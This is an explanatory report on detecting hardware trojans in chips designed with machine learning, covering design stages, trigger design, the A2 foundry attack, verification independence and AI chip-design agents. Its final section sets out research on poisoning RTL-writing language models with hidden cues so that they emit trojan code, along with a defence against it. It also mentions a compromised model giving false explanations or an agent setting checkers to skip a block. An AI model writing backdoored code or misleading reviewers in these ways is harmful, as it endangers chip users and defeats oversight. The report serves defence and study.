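# Detecting hardware trojans in chips designed by machine learning

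## What a hardware trojan is and how a chip is made

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry at any point between its specification and its delivery. It may leak data, disable the chip or give an outsider control of the machine that contains it. The name comes from software, where a Trojan horse is a program that hides a harmful function behind a useful one. Unlike a software trojan, which a patch can remove, a hardware trojan stays until someone replaces the chip.

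Concern about hardware trojans predates machine learning in chip design and comes from the way the industry divides its work. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $15–20 billion by 2020, so most chip designers send their work to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips from other companies' layouts. Designers also buy ready-made circuit blocks and depend on electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software that turns a written description of a circuit into a checked layout. Each of these suppliers could alter the chip. A machine-learning design flow, in which trained models write code, arrange the layout, predict problems or operate the EDA tools, adds more opportunities to alter the chip and can send it to the foundry without anyone having examined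 the layout.

### From specification to packaged chip

A processor's privilege check is a useful example to follow through these stages because it is tiny but important to security. A processor runs the operating system in a privileged mode and ordinary programs in a user mode, and a single stored bit records the current mode. The check blocks instructions from accessing protected memory unless that bit is 1.

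The check begins as a rule in the chip's specification that only privileged code may access protected memory. The architects who write the specification could add an exception, such as a maintenance mode that skips the check. The exception would look like a feature, and it would be very hard to catch later because engineers judge all subsequent work against the specification.

Engineers then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, text in a language such as Verilog that describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. The privilege check takes about one line, which allows access if the mode bit is 1 or the address is unprotected. A team member, the vendor of a bought-in block, or a model that writes code could insert a trojan by adding another "or" to that line and a few lines elsewhere that compute whether the added condition is true. According to *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating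 trojans with language models, attackers often put such lines in small modules where signals seldom change and tests reach less. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey, notes that a trojan in a bought-in block can infect every design that uses the block, and that inserting a trojan early costs the attacker less.

Synthesis software translates the RTL code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. The privilege check becomes an inverter, an OR gate and a storage cell for the mode bit, among millions of gates with machine-generated names. Whoever supplies or runs the synthesis tool could add gates that correspond to no line of the code, and so could the contractors who add test circuitry. *Hardware Trojan Detection through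 Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) counts these contractors as untrusted because they have access to the whole design. Some alterations can be consistent with the RTL code, because designers leave a circuit's behaviour undefined for inputs they expect never to occur. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) cites earlier work that used these "don't care" states to trigger trojans.

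Placement and routing turn the netlist into geometry. The software lays a grid over the core of the chip and puts each gate on it as a standard cell, a ready-made layout for one small logic function. It then connects the cells with wires in the metal layers above. Together, these steps set the position of the OR gate and the path of the wire from the mode bit. A layout engineer, an outside contractor or a compromised tool could put a few extra cells in the gaps and run a wire from them to the mode bit. An attacker could also do damage by changing the geometry without changing the logic. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that subtle shifts in line spacing can drastically shorten a component's life.

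Before manufacture, the layout must pass sign-off, the final set of checks that signals arrive on time, every shape follows the foundry's manufacturing rules, and the layout matches the netlist. A layout with a trojan can pass all of them if the trojan is already in the netlist and follows the same rules as everything else.

The design company then exports a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that describes the geometry of every layer. The privilege check is now a small, unmarked cluster of rectangles among an enormous number of others. Anyone who handles the file on its way to the foundry, or who makes the masks that print its patterns onto silicon, could add, move or delete shapes.

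An attacker at the foundry can also insert a trojan. Trippel and colleagues distinguish additive trojans, which add components or wires, from substitution trojans, which remove little-used logic to make room for new circuits, and subtractive trojans, which only remove logic. They focus on additive trojans because they know of no stealthy, controllable trojan of the other two types. Enlarging the chip would reveal the change, so the attacker has to fit the new circuit into space that the layout left empty. Moving existing circuits to make room can cause timing faults, and it delays a production run that usually takes about three months.

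A2, the best-known demonstration of a foundry attack, fits within those limits. Researchers at the University of Michigan added a very small analog circuit to a processor's finished layout. The circuit contains a capacitor that gains charge as a program repeats a certain operation. Once the capacitor is full, the program obtains the operating system's privileges. The attacker needs only user-level code to trigger the circuit, and the RTL code, the netlist and the designer's own copy of the layout file remain unaltered.

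Finally, an assembly company cuts the silicon wafer into chips, tests them and seals them in packages. Laboratory tools can rewire a finished chip, but the work is slow and must be done one chip at a time. An attacker at the assembly company or a distributor would find it easier to replace the whole chip, which is counterfeiting and requires different checks.

### Triggers, payloads and effects

Most trojans have a trigger, the condition that activates them, and a payload, what they do once activated. In A2, the trigger is the repeated operation and the payload is the change of privilege. Trippel and colleagues describe the ideal trigger as small, stealthy and controllable, meaning that it needs few or no extra components, ordinary use almost never sets it off, and the attacker can set it off at will.

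Researchers usually classify trojans by the stage of insertion, the type of trigger and the effect, and sometimes by their location on the chip. The simplest type has no trigger and is always on, like a thinned wire that fails under heavy use. Other trojans activate when a set of internal wires carries a particular value or sequence of values, or when a counter reaches some total (a "time bomb"). A trigger can also depend on something outside the chip, such as a radio signal or the temperature. The information-flow survey adds an unusual case in which the trigger fires during the design process, so the finished chip contains the payload but no trigger signal for a detection algorithm to find.

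*TrojanLoC* sorts trojans' effects into four types, which the privilege check can illustrate. A change of function would let a user program through. An information leak would leave the check working but send protected data out by another route. Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology had such a trojan built into a real chip, and in a test it leaked eight bits of data through variations in its power consumption. Denial of service would make the check refuse every program, including the operating system. Performance degradation would slow the check down or wear it out early.

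### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

Engineers simulate a chip before manufacture to find design mistakes, and test the finished chip to find manufacturing defects. They design both rounds of tests to catch accidental faults. Manufacturing defects occur at random places, but an attacker chooses a trojan's location and trigger with some idea of what the tests cover.

Suppose the trigger is one exact 64-bit value on the data lines near the privilege check. There are 2^64, or about 1.84 × 10^19, possible values. A tester that applies a billion random values a second gets through N ≈ 3.16 × 10^16 of them in a year, and the chance that at least one of them fires the trigger is

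1 − (1 − 2^−64)^N ≈ N / 2^64 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.2 per cent. The average wait would be some 585 years. A 32-bit trigger would take about four seconds on average, so everything depends on the width. Buying more testers helps only for a while. A thousand of them running for a year would have roughly an 82 per cent chance of success, but ten more bits in the trigger would cancel the gain. The extra bits are cheap, too: recognising a 64-bit value takes about twenty four-input gates and some inverters, which is nothing on a modern chip. And a billion tests a second is generous, because software that simulates a whole processor gate by gate often manages thousands of clock cycles a second or fewer.

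Even when a test fires a trojan's trigger, someone must still notice the result. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) points out that comparing a chip's responses with the expected ones does not reveal a trojan that leaks information but leaves the responses correct.

Measurements of power consumption and timing should fill some of this gap. They can reveal a complicated trigger, because its many gates disturb the chip's power and timing, while a simple trigger is likely to fire during functional tests. A2 evades both methods because its analog trigger is small and rarely fires by accident.

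### Golden references and compromised models

Most checks for trojans work by comparison, so they need a golden reference, which is a design file, model or physical chip that the checker assumes to be free of trojans. If that assumption is wrong, the check can produce a false negative, meaning that it passes a trojan as clean. For example, if the RTL code already contains the extra "or" in the privilege check, a netlist that matches the code contains it too. Equivalence checking, a mathematical proof that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically, will then confirm the match.

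A model that designs chips can itself be compromised by data poisoning, which means tampering with its training data so that it misbehaves. For instance, somebody might publish Verilog code with subtly weak privilege checks, and a model trained on that code could learn to write weak checks for all its users.

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a feature that the attacker chose. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by editing the model directly. A sample of ordinary inputs will probably never include the feature, so testing the model on them is likely to miss the backdoor, just as testing a chip is likely to miss a trojan with a rare trigger.

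An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly so that an otherwise sound model gives a wrong answer. For example, a few harmless-looking shapes in a layout can cause a fault-predicting model to miss a defect. This requires no access to the model's training. Poisoned data, backdoored models and adversarial inputs are not themselves hardware trojans. The first two may lead to one if the bad output ends up in the circuit, and an adversarial input may help one get past a check.

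### The public record

Official concern in the United States dates mainly from the early 2000s. According to the National Academies, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency set up an office in 2004 to secure access to trusted chips, and it began the Trusted Foundry Program through a contract with IBM. A year later, in the fullest public statement of the problem, the Defense Science Board concluded that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", and that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect unwanted changes. SEMATECH, an industry consortium, explained in one of the board's briefings that a non-destructive scan would have to resolve individual devices and layers through the packaging. Imaging has improved since then, so this is the most outdated part of the board's 2005 assessment.

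However, the report described an opportunity for attackers and documented no attack. Cohen (2007) told Congress that studies at the Institute for Defense Analyses had found "plausible instances" of real threats to chip integrity, but withheld the details. By 2017 the emphasis had moved away from guaranteed suppliers. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that a later Defense Science Board task force found a government-owned foundry too expensive and asked for a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust.

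The closest thing to a public discovery of a hardware trojan came in 2012. Skorobogatov and Woods examined the ProASIC3, a chip from Actel (by then part of Microsemi) that customers configure after manufacture and that is widely used in military and industrial systems. They used the chip's test port to find undocumented commands protected by a secret key, and extracted the key by analysing the chip's power consumption. The key let them read back the customer's configuration, which the manufacturer had said was impossible. They called this a backdoor, rather than an ordinary undocumented test command, because it bypassed the chip's security.

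Microsemi denied the charge. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* quotes the company as saying that the function was an internal test facility, disabled in all shipped devices and reachable on a programmed chip only with the customer's passcode. According to Evertiq, the researchers replied that customers had to program a special fuse to get full protection and that the company did not tell them so. Press reports blamed China, but Skorobogatov says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the researchers never did. He adds that Microsemi confirmed the function to be the factory test interface. The hidden access was therefore real and in the silicon, but nobody has shown malice, and Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* presents carelessness and state sabotage as equally possible. A poorly protected test feature in the maker's own design is a serious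 vulnerability, but it is not a trojan unless there was malicious intent.

Bloomberg Businessweek's report of October 2018 is weaker evidence. It alleged that Chinese spies had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon, through tiny components on server motherboards made in China. Apple, Amazon and the board maker Supermicro disputed the story, and British and US security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has since produced technical evidence for it. Even if the story were true, the spies would have added parts to a circuit board without altering its existing chips.

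The same distinction applies to the cryptocurrency wallets that made news in October 2026, although in their case the tampering is beyond doubt. The wallet maker Ledger announced that thieves had used implants in devices from a reseller in Southeast Asia. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, puts the loss at around $102 million, while Zorz (2026), in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*, puts it at $93 million. The implants were extra components that captured the owner's recovery phrase and sent it out over the mobile network. Antipov (2026), in *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы*, describes two wallets from a rival brand, Trezor, in which criminals had replaced the microcontroller with their own chip and altered firmware. When the manufacturer's software ran its authenticity check, the replacement chip supplied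 a copy of the genuine firmware and passed. The same kind of substitution could undermine hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip that enforce or report compliance with a rule, for example by verifying the chip's location. An inspector can put little trust in such a report if it comes from different hardware than the inspector assumes.

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious change to the silicon of a commercial chip. The working examples come from researchers, and Communications of the ACM found no sign that anyone had used one of them, A2, in a real attack. It is hard to know how reassuring this is. Full reverse engineering is slow and expensive, and it can miss a trojan that is present in only a fraction of the chips, so few buyers would have found one. A government that found one might well keep it secret. But the wallet thieves took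 around $100 million by adding parts to a circuit board, and an attacker with such cheap options has little reason to corrupt a foundry.

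## Deciding which parts of a machine-learning design flow to trust

Which golden reference is available depends on which design jobs the models do. If a model only positions circuits, the designer's netlist can still serve as the reference. An agent, meaning a model that operates software tools by itself over many steps, may write the code, the tests and the layout, which leaves little except the specification to use as a reference.

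### What models do in chip design in late 2026

The best-known use of machine learning in chip design is placement. In 2021 Google researchers published a method, later named AlphaChip, based on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model puts the chip's large blocks, mostly memories, on a grid one at a time. Conventional software then fills in the standard cells, and the model receives a score for the result, roughly

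reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density),

where λ and γ set how heavily crowded wiring and crowded cells count against it. According to 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), AlphaChip went on to improve the layouts of three generations of Google's own AI processor, the TPU. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who rebuilt the method, reported in 2023 that older techniques and a commercial tool often did as well or better. Google replied that they had skipped the model's pre-training and used far less computing power.

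A placement model takes a netlist and returns positions, so engineers can confirm that the layout still matches the netlist. But the model also influences where the gaps in the layout lie, and an attacker at the foundry needs gaps to insert a trojan.

A second use is tuning. Synthesis and routing tools have many settings, and engineers can spend weeks looking for a good combination. A tuning program runs the tool repeatedly, measures the power, speed and area of each result, and uses these measurements to choose the next settings. In March 2023, Synopsys (2023), one of the three big EDA vendors, advertised the first 100 commercial tape-outs (releases of a finished layout to the foundry) of chips designed with its AI. A tuner adds no gates of its own, but it could pick a setting that relaxes a check, so it should not be able to change the sign-off settings.

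Agents are newer. In September 2025 Synopsys (2025) still listed its AgentEngineer technology as under development, with one prototype shown. A year later, in *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, it announced a range of agents for long tasks and a platform to run them. Its rivals Cadence and Siemens have agents too. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, found that the three companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that all their agents still depend on older tools. The agent chooses what to run and change, and established software does the calculations.

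OpenAI and Synopsys's joint announcement of 30 September 2026, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, describes a model trained specifically to operate Synopsys's tools. Engineers will set an objective, such as lowering power or closing a gap in verification. Agents will repeatedly run the tools, interpret the results and change the design, and the engineers will review the outcome. The companies plan to sell the model, tool licences and computing power as one service on OpenAI's infrastructure, and some chip companies have begun early trials. A customer who buys the whole bundle will get both the design work and the checks on it from the same suppliers.

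Models have already changed circuits in real products. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, went from design to production in nine months, and OpenAI says its models sped up the work. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), summarised in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), reports that the models' changes cut the standard-cell area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13 per cent and its matrix unit by about 10 per cent. For AMD, the models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in a flagship graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, notes the claim that this packed a year of development into less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture.

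These are improvements to individual blocks. None of the announcements describes a commercial chip that an agent alone took from specification to finished layout. For Jalapeño, OpenAI led the architecture and Broadcom, an established chip company, implemented it.

### Design Conductor, from 219 words to a layout

An agent called Design Conductor has carried out the whole design of a small processor. It is a harness, made by the company Verkor, that directs existing language models towards a goal. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave it a 219-word requirements document for a processor called VerCore. The processor had to run RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, in a simple five-stage pipeline and average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The target clock rate was 1.6 GHz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, the free layout software OpenROAD,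 and Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves.

The agent produced several versions of the processor and their layouts in 12 hours without human help. The designs reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, with a benchmark score close to that of a cheap Intel processor from 2011.

The agent began with a written design proposal. A subagent reviewed the multiplier by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle and approved it with two "major concerns". The agent then wrote each module with a testbench, a program that feeds the module inputs and checks its outputs. After the modules passed, it built a larger testbench that ran complete programs on the simulated processor and compared the register contents and memory accesses with Spike's.

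In one run, the processor's third register write went to register 5 instead of register 2 and contained a different value. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the pipeline had executed an instruction it should have discarded after a jump. Once the processor's results matched Spike's on every test program, the agent worked on speed, changing the RTL code whenever the timing reports showed a path that was too slow.

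This is a sensible way to find bugs, and Spike is a useful reference because other people wrote it. It is a much weaker check for trojans. The comparison covers only the programs the agent ran, including the CoreMark benchmark and a program that computes MD5 checksums. A rare trigger would have stayed dormant, and a leak through power consumption would not have changed any register. The agent also wrote the testbenches, including the code that checks whether two results agree. Krishna and colleagues do not describe an equivalence check between the RTL code and the final netlist.

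No one has tested VerCore in silicon either. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that Verkor had validated it only in simulation and had not manufactured it. VerCore's layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. No foundry runs that process, so Verkor's description of the layout as "tape-out ready" holds only within the kit. A manufacturable version would need a real foundry's cells and rules, and therefore a new layout and new checks.

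VerCore is also tiny. Without its memories it occupies 2,809 square micrometres, while a large AI chip of 800 square millimetres is about 285,000 times bigger. Krishna and colleagues say that the agent also fixed faults in the code of a much more complicated processor, and that size alone was not an obstacle. They still think experienced architects must guide the agent. They report that the models sometimes treated Verilog, which describes circuits that all operate at once, like ordinary software that runs line by line.

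Verkor's next paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that the agent built an AI inference accelerator in about 80 hours. It also acknowledges an objection from people in the industry that the first task may have been easier than it looked, because the models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training. Training on public code also leaves the models open to data poisoning.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) moves the tests from simulation to hardware by running the agent's processors on a reprogrammable chip as part of the design loop. The chip runs much faster than a detailed simulator, so it can get through far more test programs, but random tests would still have almost no chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger.

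### Three meanings of "opaque"

People often call chips designed by machine learning opaque. They may mean that nobody read the layout, that nobody can explain why the tool chose it, or that nobody independent checked it. Only the lack of an independent check is a serious problem for finding trojans.

Even for a large conventional chip, nobody reads the whole layout. Placement and routing became automatic decades ago, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. Engineers look at particular regions when a tool reports a problem, and otherwise rely on software to compare the layout with the netlist. Reading the whole layout would not help much anyway, because a trojan made from the same standard cells as the surrounding circuit looks like ordinary logic. The reader would have to work out what each cell is for.

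Another objection to machine-generated designs is that they come without an explanation. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes an extreme case, a processor that a learning method generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The processor ran Linux, and according to the paper, the method "completely eliminated" manual programming and verification. Since no engineer designed the gates, no engineer had a reason for any particular one. But a checker doesn't need those reasons if there is a trustworthy description of what the circuit should do and a way to prove that it does that and nothing more. Asking the model for its reasons would add little, since a compromised model could give a plausible but false explanation.

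A model's explanations matter when there is no precise specification to check the design against. If a model adds an "or" to the line of RTL code that checks privilege, and the specification is a page of English, a reviewer has to ask what the addition is for. Unexplained placements also make layout review less effective, though this is a smaller loss. Experienced engineers notice when something looks odd, but if a model's placements often look odd to them, they will learn to ignore the oddness.

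Independence decides whether a check can find anything. Suppose two checks each miss a certain trojan 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that one attacker has compromised something both checks depend on, such as a shared cell library or the agent that runs them, and that both then fail. The chance that the trojan gets through becomes

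0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595,

or about 6 per cent. A third check with the same dependence brings this down only to about 5.1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general: once the shared weakness dominates, more checks of the same kind achieve almost nothing.

Verkor has promised to publish VerCore's RTL code and the scripts that rebuild the layout, which would let outsiders supply some of this independence by running other tools on them. Commercial chip companies rarely publish so much, and they have a strong incentive to automate checking along with design. Krishna and colleagues note that verification often accounts for an estimated half or more of a chip's development cost.

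### How trust passes back to the specification

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account of this problem in a lecture about software, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He altered a compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and produce a version that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong.

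But anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick, so Thompson added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both alterations into the result. He compiled this version once, installed it and then deleted the additions from the source. From then on, the clean source compiled into a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program from source that was also clean.

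Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and extended the warning to assemblers and to microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor. He credited the idea to an earlier Air Force security review. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about Thompson's lecture, lists real attacks of this kind involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

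A chip passes through more translations than a program does, and each one raises Thompson's problem. Number the descriptions of a chip in order: the specification is 0, the RTL code 1, the netlist 2, the layout file 3 and the finished chip 4. Suppose a trojan first appears in description k, and the later steps copy it faithfully. A comparison of description j with an earlier description i can then reveal it only if

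i < k ≤ j.

Comparing two descriptions of a chip can expose a trojan only if the earlier description predates the trojan and the later one contains it. The A2 trojan entered at the foundry, so k = 4, and comparing the chip with the designer's layout file could expose it. If a synthesis tool had added the same backdoor to the netlist, k would be 2. The chip would match the layout and the layout would match the netlist, so only a comparison with the RTL code or the specification could expose the backdoor. Researchers who photograph chips under a microscope and compare them with the layout file therefore assume that the file is clean.

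A trojan in the specification has k = 0. No description comes before it, so someone has to read the specification and decide whether its requirements are right.

The last step before that is also the weakest, because it relies on a specification in English, which lacks the exact meaning that lets software prove a netlist matches RTL code. Krishna and colleagues had to write their specification in a "deliberate, tight" way. When they left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor, which the remaining requirements allowed. Similarly, according to 凤凰网, models in OpenAI's tests that designed a processor from a written specification could omit performance counters or some extra instructions, so their higher scores did not always mean a better design. A specification loose enough to allow missing features will usually allow added ones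 too.

Rewriting existing code is safer in this respect, because the engineers keep the original as a reference. In the AMD work, the models used Synopsys tools to verify that a rewritten block did the same job as the original. However, one change to a Jalapeño multiplier shortened its delay from two clock cycles to one, so the old and new circuits give the same answers at different times. A check that requires identical behaviour in every cycle would reject a correct design, so the engineers have to specify exactly which difference to allow.

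David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a partial answer to Thompson's problem, called "diverse double-compiling". The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and the process is repeatable, the final output should be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit. The second compiler may contain trojans, as long as they do not affect this test in the same way as any in the suspect compiler.

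Chip designers can use the same principle, but not the exact method. Two synthesis tools will produce different netlists from the same RTL code, so a bit-for-bit comparison would always fail. An equivalence checker can instead compare how the netlists behave. If an extra gate changes the behaviour of one, the checker will find a mismatch, even if nobody knows beforehand which netlist is clean. The comparison won't reveal a trojan in the RTL code, because both netlists will inherit it.

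The method does not work well for the trained model itself. A model is made from a huge body of training data by a process that rarely gives identical results twice, so it usually can't be rebuilt exactly, as a program can be from its source code. It is usually more practical to distrust the model and check its output.

### What each attacker leaves intact

Under the rule for comparisons, whether to trust a description of the design depends on whether an attacker could have changed it. A checker finds the earliest description that an attacker could have changed and uses the one before it as the reference.

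| Attacker | Last usable reference | Check that applies | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a bought-in block of RTL code | The buyer's own specification for the block | Searching the code for hidden logic, and testing it against the buyer's security rules | Behaviour that the specification neither requires nor forbids |
| Maker of the synthesis or layout tool | The RTL code | Equivalence checking with another company's tool, then comparing the layout with the checked netlist | Changes to undefined behaviour, or to geometry that leaves the logic alone |
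| Poisoned model that only places circuits | The netlist | Comparing the layout with the netlist | Gaps that suit an attacker at the foundry |
| Poisoned model that writes the code or runs the whole flow | The specification, and outside models such as Spike | Searching the code, and running tests that the model did not write and cannot edit | Rare triggers, and leaks that leave the results correct |
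| Insider at the design company | The last version approved before the insider had access | Comparing current files with a protected archive, and review by a second person | A trojan that the insider wrote into the original |
| Foundry | The designer's own copy of the layout file | Comparing microscope images with the layout, and measuring working chips | A trojan in chips that nobody inspects |

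The two kinds of poisoned model differ so much because one can change more descriptions of the chip than the other. A compromised agent that runs the whole flow is worse than a corrupt synthesis tool because it writes the RTL code, netlist and layout, so none of the three can serve as a reference for the others. A company can reduce this risk by splitting the work. One agent could write the RTL code, and people or an unrelated system could review it before another agent, which has no permission to change the code, starts on the layout. The reviewed code then serves as the reference for everything after it.

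The company can freeze a file with little effort by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and storing it where neither the agents nor most of the staff can write. The checking tools, their settings and the cell library need the same protection. Even a perfect RTL reference is no use if an agent can configure the checker to skip the block that contains the privilege check. A company that buys GPT-Synopsys would do well to run its final equivalence check with a competing vendor's software and on its own machines.

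An insider is harder to deal with because the table's reference depends on when that person gained access. Someone who joined halfway through the project leaves earlier versions intact, but an architect who was there from the start may leave no intact version. Attackers can also work together. If one government controls both the tool maker and the foundry, the checker has to use the earlier of the two references, the RTL code, and find a way to compare the finished chip with it.

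This leaves the specification, which no comparison can protect. A 219-word specification is easy to read in full but rules out very little. The thousands of pages that specify a commercial processor rule out more, but they also give an attacker more places to hide an exception. One compromise is to keep a separate short list of things the chip must never do, such as let an instruction in user mode read protected memory. A few people who had no part in the design can read the list in an afternoon, and engineers can translate many of its rules into exact statements that software can check against the RTL code.

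## Testing the design tools for poisoned data and misleading inputs

Engineers can check a model's finished work against a list of things the chip must never do, but they can also test the model before it works on a design. This testing matters most for models that write RTL code, because later steps treat their output as the reference. Models that judge layouts can fail just as often, but the damage is usually smaller and easier to catch.

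### Backdoors in models that write RTL code

Developers usually build a model that writes good Verilog by fine-tuning a general code-writing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Each example pairs a request in English with RTL code that satisfies it. Good examples are scarce, so developers collect many of them from public repositories, where attackers can also post code. Some chip companies download a finished model instead. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains that secrecy and cost can keep a company from using a large cloud model, so it may rely on a small third-party model whose training data it cannot verify.

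In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) were the first to plant backdoors in a model that writes hardware code. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on public Verilog and made 4–5 per cent of the examples malicious. For memory modules, they mixed four or five malicious examples with 95 good ones. They assumed an attacker who controls part of the data but not how the developer trains the model.

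In this section, "cue" means the feature that activates a backdoored model, to avoid confusion with the trigger of any trojan the model writes. Mankali and colleagues tried five kinds of cue: a word in the request, a word in a comment, a module name, a signal name, and a particular Verilog construct. They chose cues that are rare in ordinary Verilog so that normal requests would seldom activate the backdoor.

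The malicious code took several forms. One model, asked for an adder, wrote a correct but slow design that passes each carry from bit to bit. Another wrote a memory that returned a fixed wrong value at one of its 256 addresses. Other examples were a queue that dropped one particular byte and an arbiter (a circuit that shares a resource between users) that favoured one user whenever a certain combination of users requested it at the same time.

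The researchers then ran VerilogEval, the standard test of code quality, which gives a model a set of design tasks and simulates its answers. The usual score is pass@1, the average share of attempts that pass. The backdoored model's score was 0.97 times the clean model's with the module-name cue and 0.95 times with the signal-name cue. The scores differed so little because the test's tasks rarely use unusual words, so they almost never triggered the backdoor. The slow adder would have passed even with the cue present, since it adds correctly.

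However, most of this malicious code was crude. A test that reads all 256 addresses of the memory would find the wrong value, and an arbiter with four users has only 16 combinations to try. Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary verification after the coding stage might catch such changes and that a serious attacker would use a trojan with a rare trigger, but they did not build one. Their experiments show that a model can learn to connect a cue with bad code, but not that a complete trojan would pass a chip company's checks.

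The data is also hard to clean. Removing all comments would eliminate one of the five kinds of cue, but in testing it reduced pass@1 by a factor of 1.62.

### Semantic Consensus Decoding

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, propose a defence for users who can neither inspect a model's training data nor retrain the model. It assumes that attackers will hide the cue in words that don't affect what the circuit must do, such as remarks about style or quality. A cue made of real requirements, such as an unusual reset combined with a certain bit width, is harder to use because the victim may never ask for that combination. The combination must also be rare in normal use yet common enough in the training data for the model to learn it.

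First, a small, separate model reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, it turns "an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" into "4-bit shift register with async reset". Two Verilog engineers labelled 100 requests by hand to start its training set, and larger language models labelled and filtered the rest.

The code-writing model then processes both versions of the request. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Let ℓ_full be the scores for the full request and ℓ_key the scores for the reduced one. The defence measures the distance D between them as a root mean square over the whole vocabulary of V tokens,

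D = √[ (1/V) × Σ (ℓ_full − ℓ_key)² ],

and then chooses the next token from a mixture of the two:

ℓ = ℓ_key + e^(−βD) × (ℓ_full − ℓ_key).

The user can apply this defence without knowing the cue. The constant β sets how strict it is and defaults to 1.5. If the two sets of scores nearly agree, D is close to 0, and the model writes what it would have written without the defence. If D is 2, the weight on the difference falls to e^−3, or about 0.05, and the output depends almost entirely on the reduced request.

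Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that no backdoor can overpower the defence, but it holds only for backdoors that disturb many scores at once. They assume that D equals Δ, the amount by which the backdoor shifts the scores. The shift that remains is then Δe^(−βΔ), which never exceeds 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at the default setting. However, D can be much smaller than Δ because it averages over the whole vocabulary. If a backdoor raises the score of a single token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, D is 10/√32,000 ≈ 0.056, and the weight stays at about 0.92.

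The experiments are better evidence. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in three code-writing models of about 7 billion parameters, using three kinds of cue: a nonsense token, an extra sentence and an adjective of the RTL-Breaker type. The trojan was a hidden register that stored a copy of the module's input and had no effect on its output. When every request contained a cue, the models wrote this trojan in 89 per cent of the VerilogEval tasks, and the defence cut that to 2.16 per cent. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 93 per cent to 1.39 or 2.57 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The best rival method on VerilogEval, which asked GPT-5 to rephrase each request, left the rate at 24 per cent. GPT-5 sometimes replaced the suspicious adjective with a synonym, which could also trigger the backdoor.

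The undefended models in these experiments wrote a trojan into most modules, yet their pass@1 scores on VerilogEval ranged from 2.6 points below those of clean models to 5.8 points above, so a buyer who chose a model by its score could easily have picked a backdoored one.

The defence held up across a range of poisoning rates and model sizes, which Yang and colleagues tested on the Qwen2.5-Coder family:

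| Model and share of poisoned data | Attack success without defence | With Semantic Consensus Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1% | 45.5% | 1.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, 10% | 97.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, 5% | 78.6% | 3.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, 5% | 94.2% | 4.3% |

Larger models learned the backdoor more reliably, so choosing a larger model does not protect against it. The defence did not make the code worse, and for one of the three models it raised pass@1 by almost nine points over the clean version.

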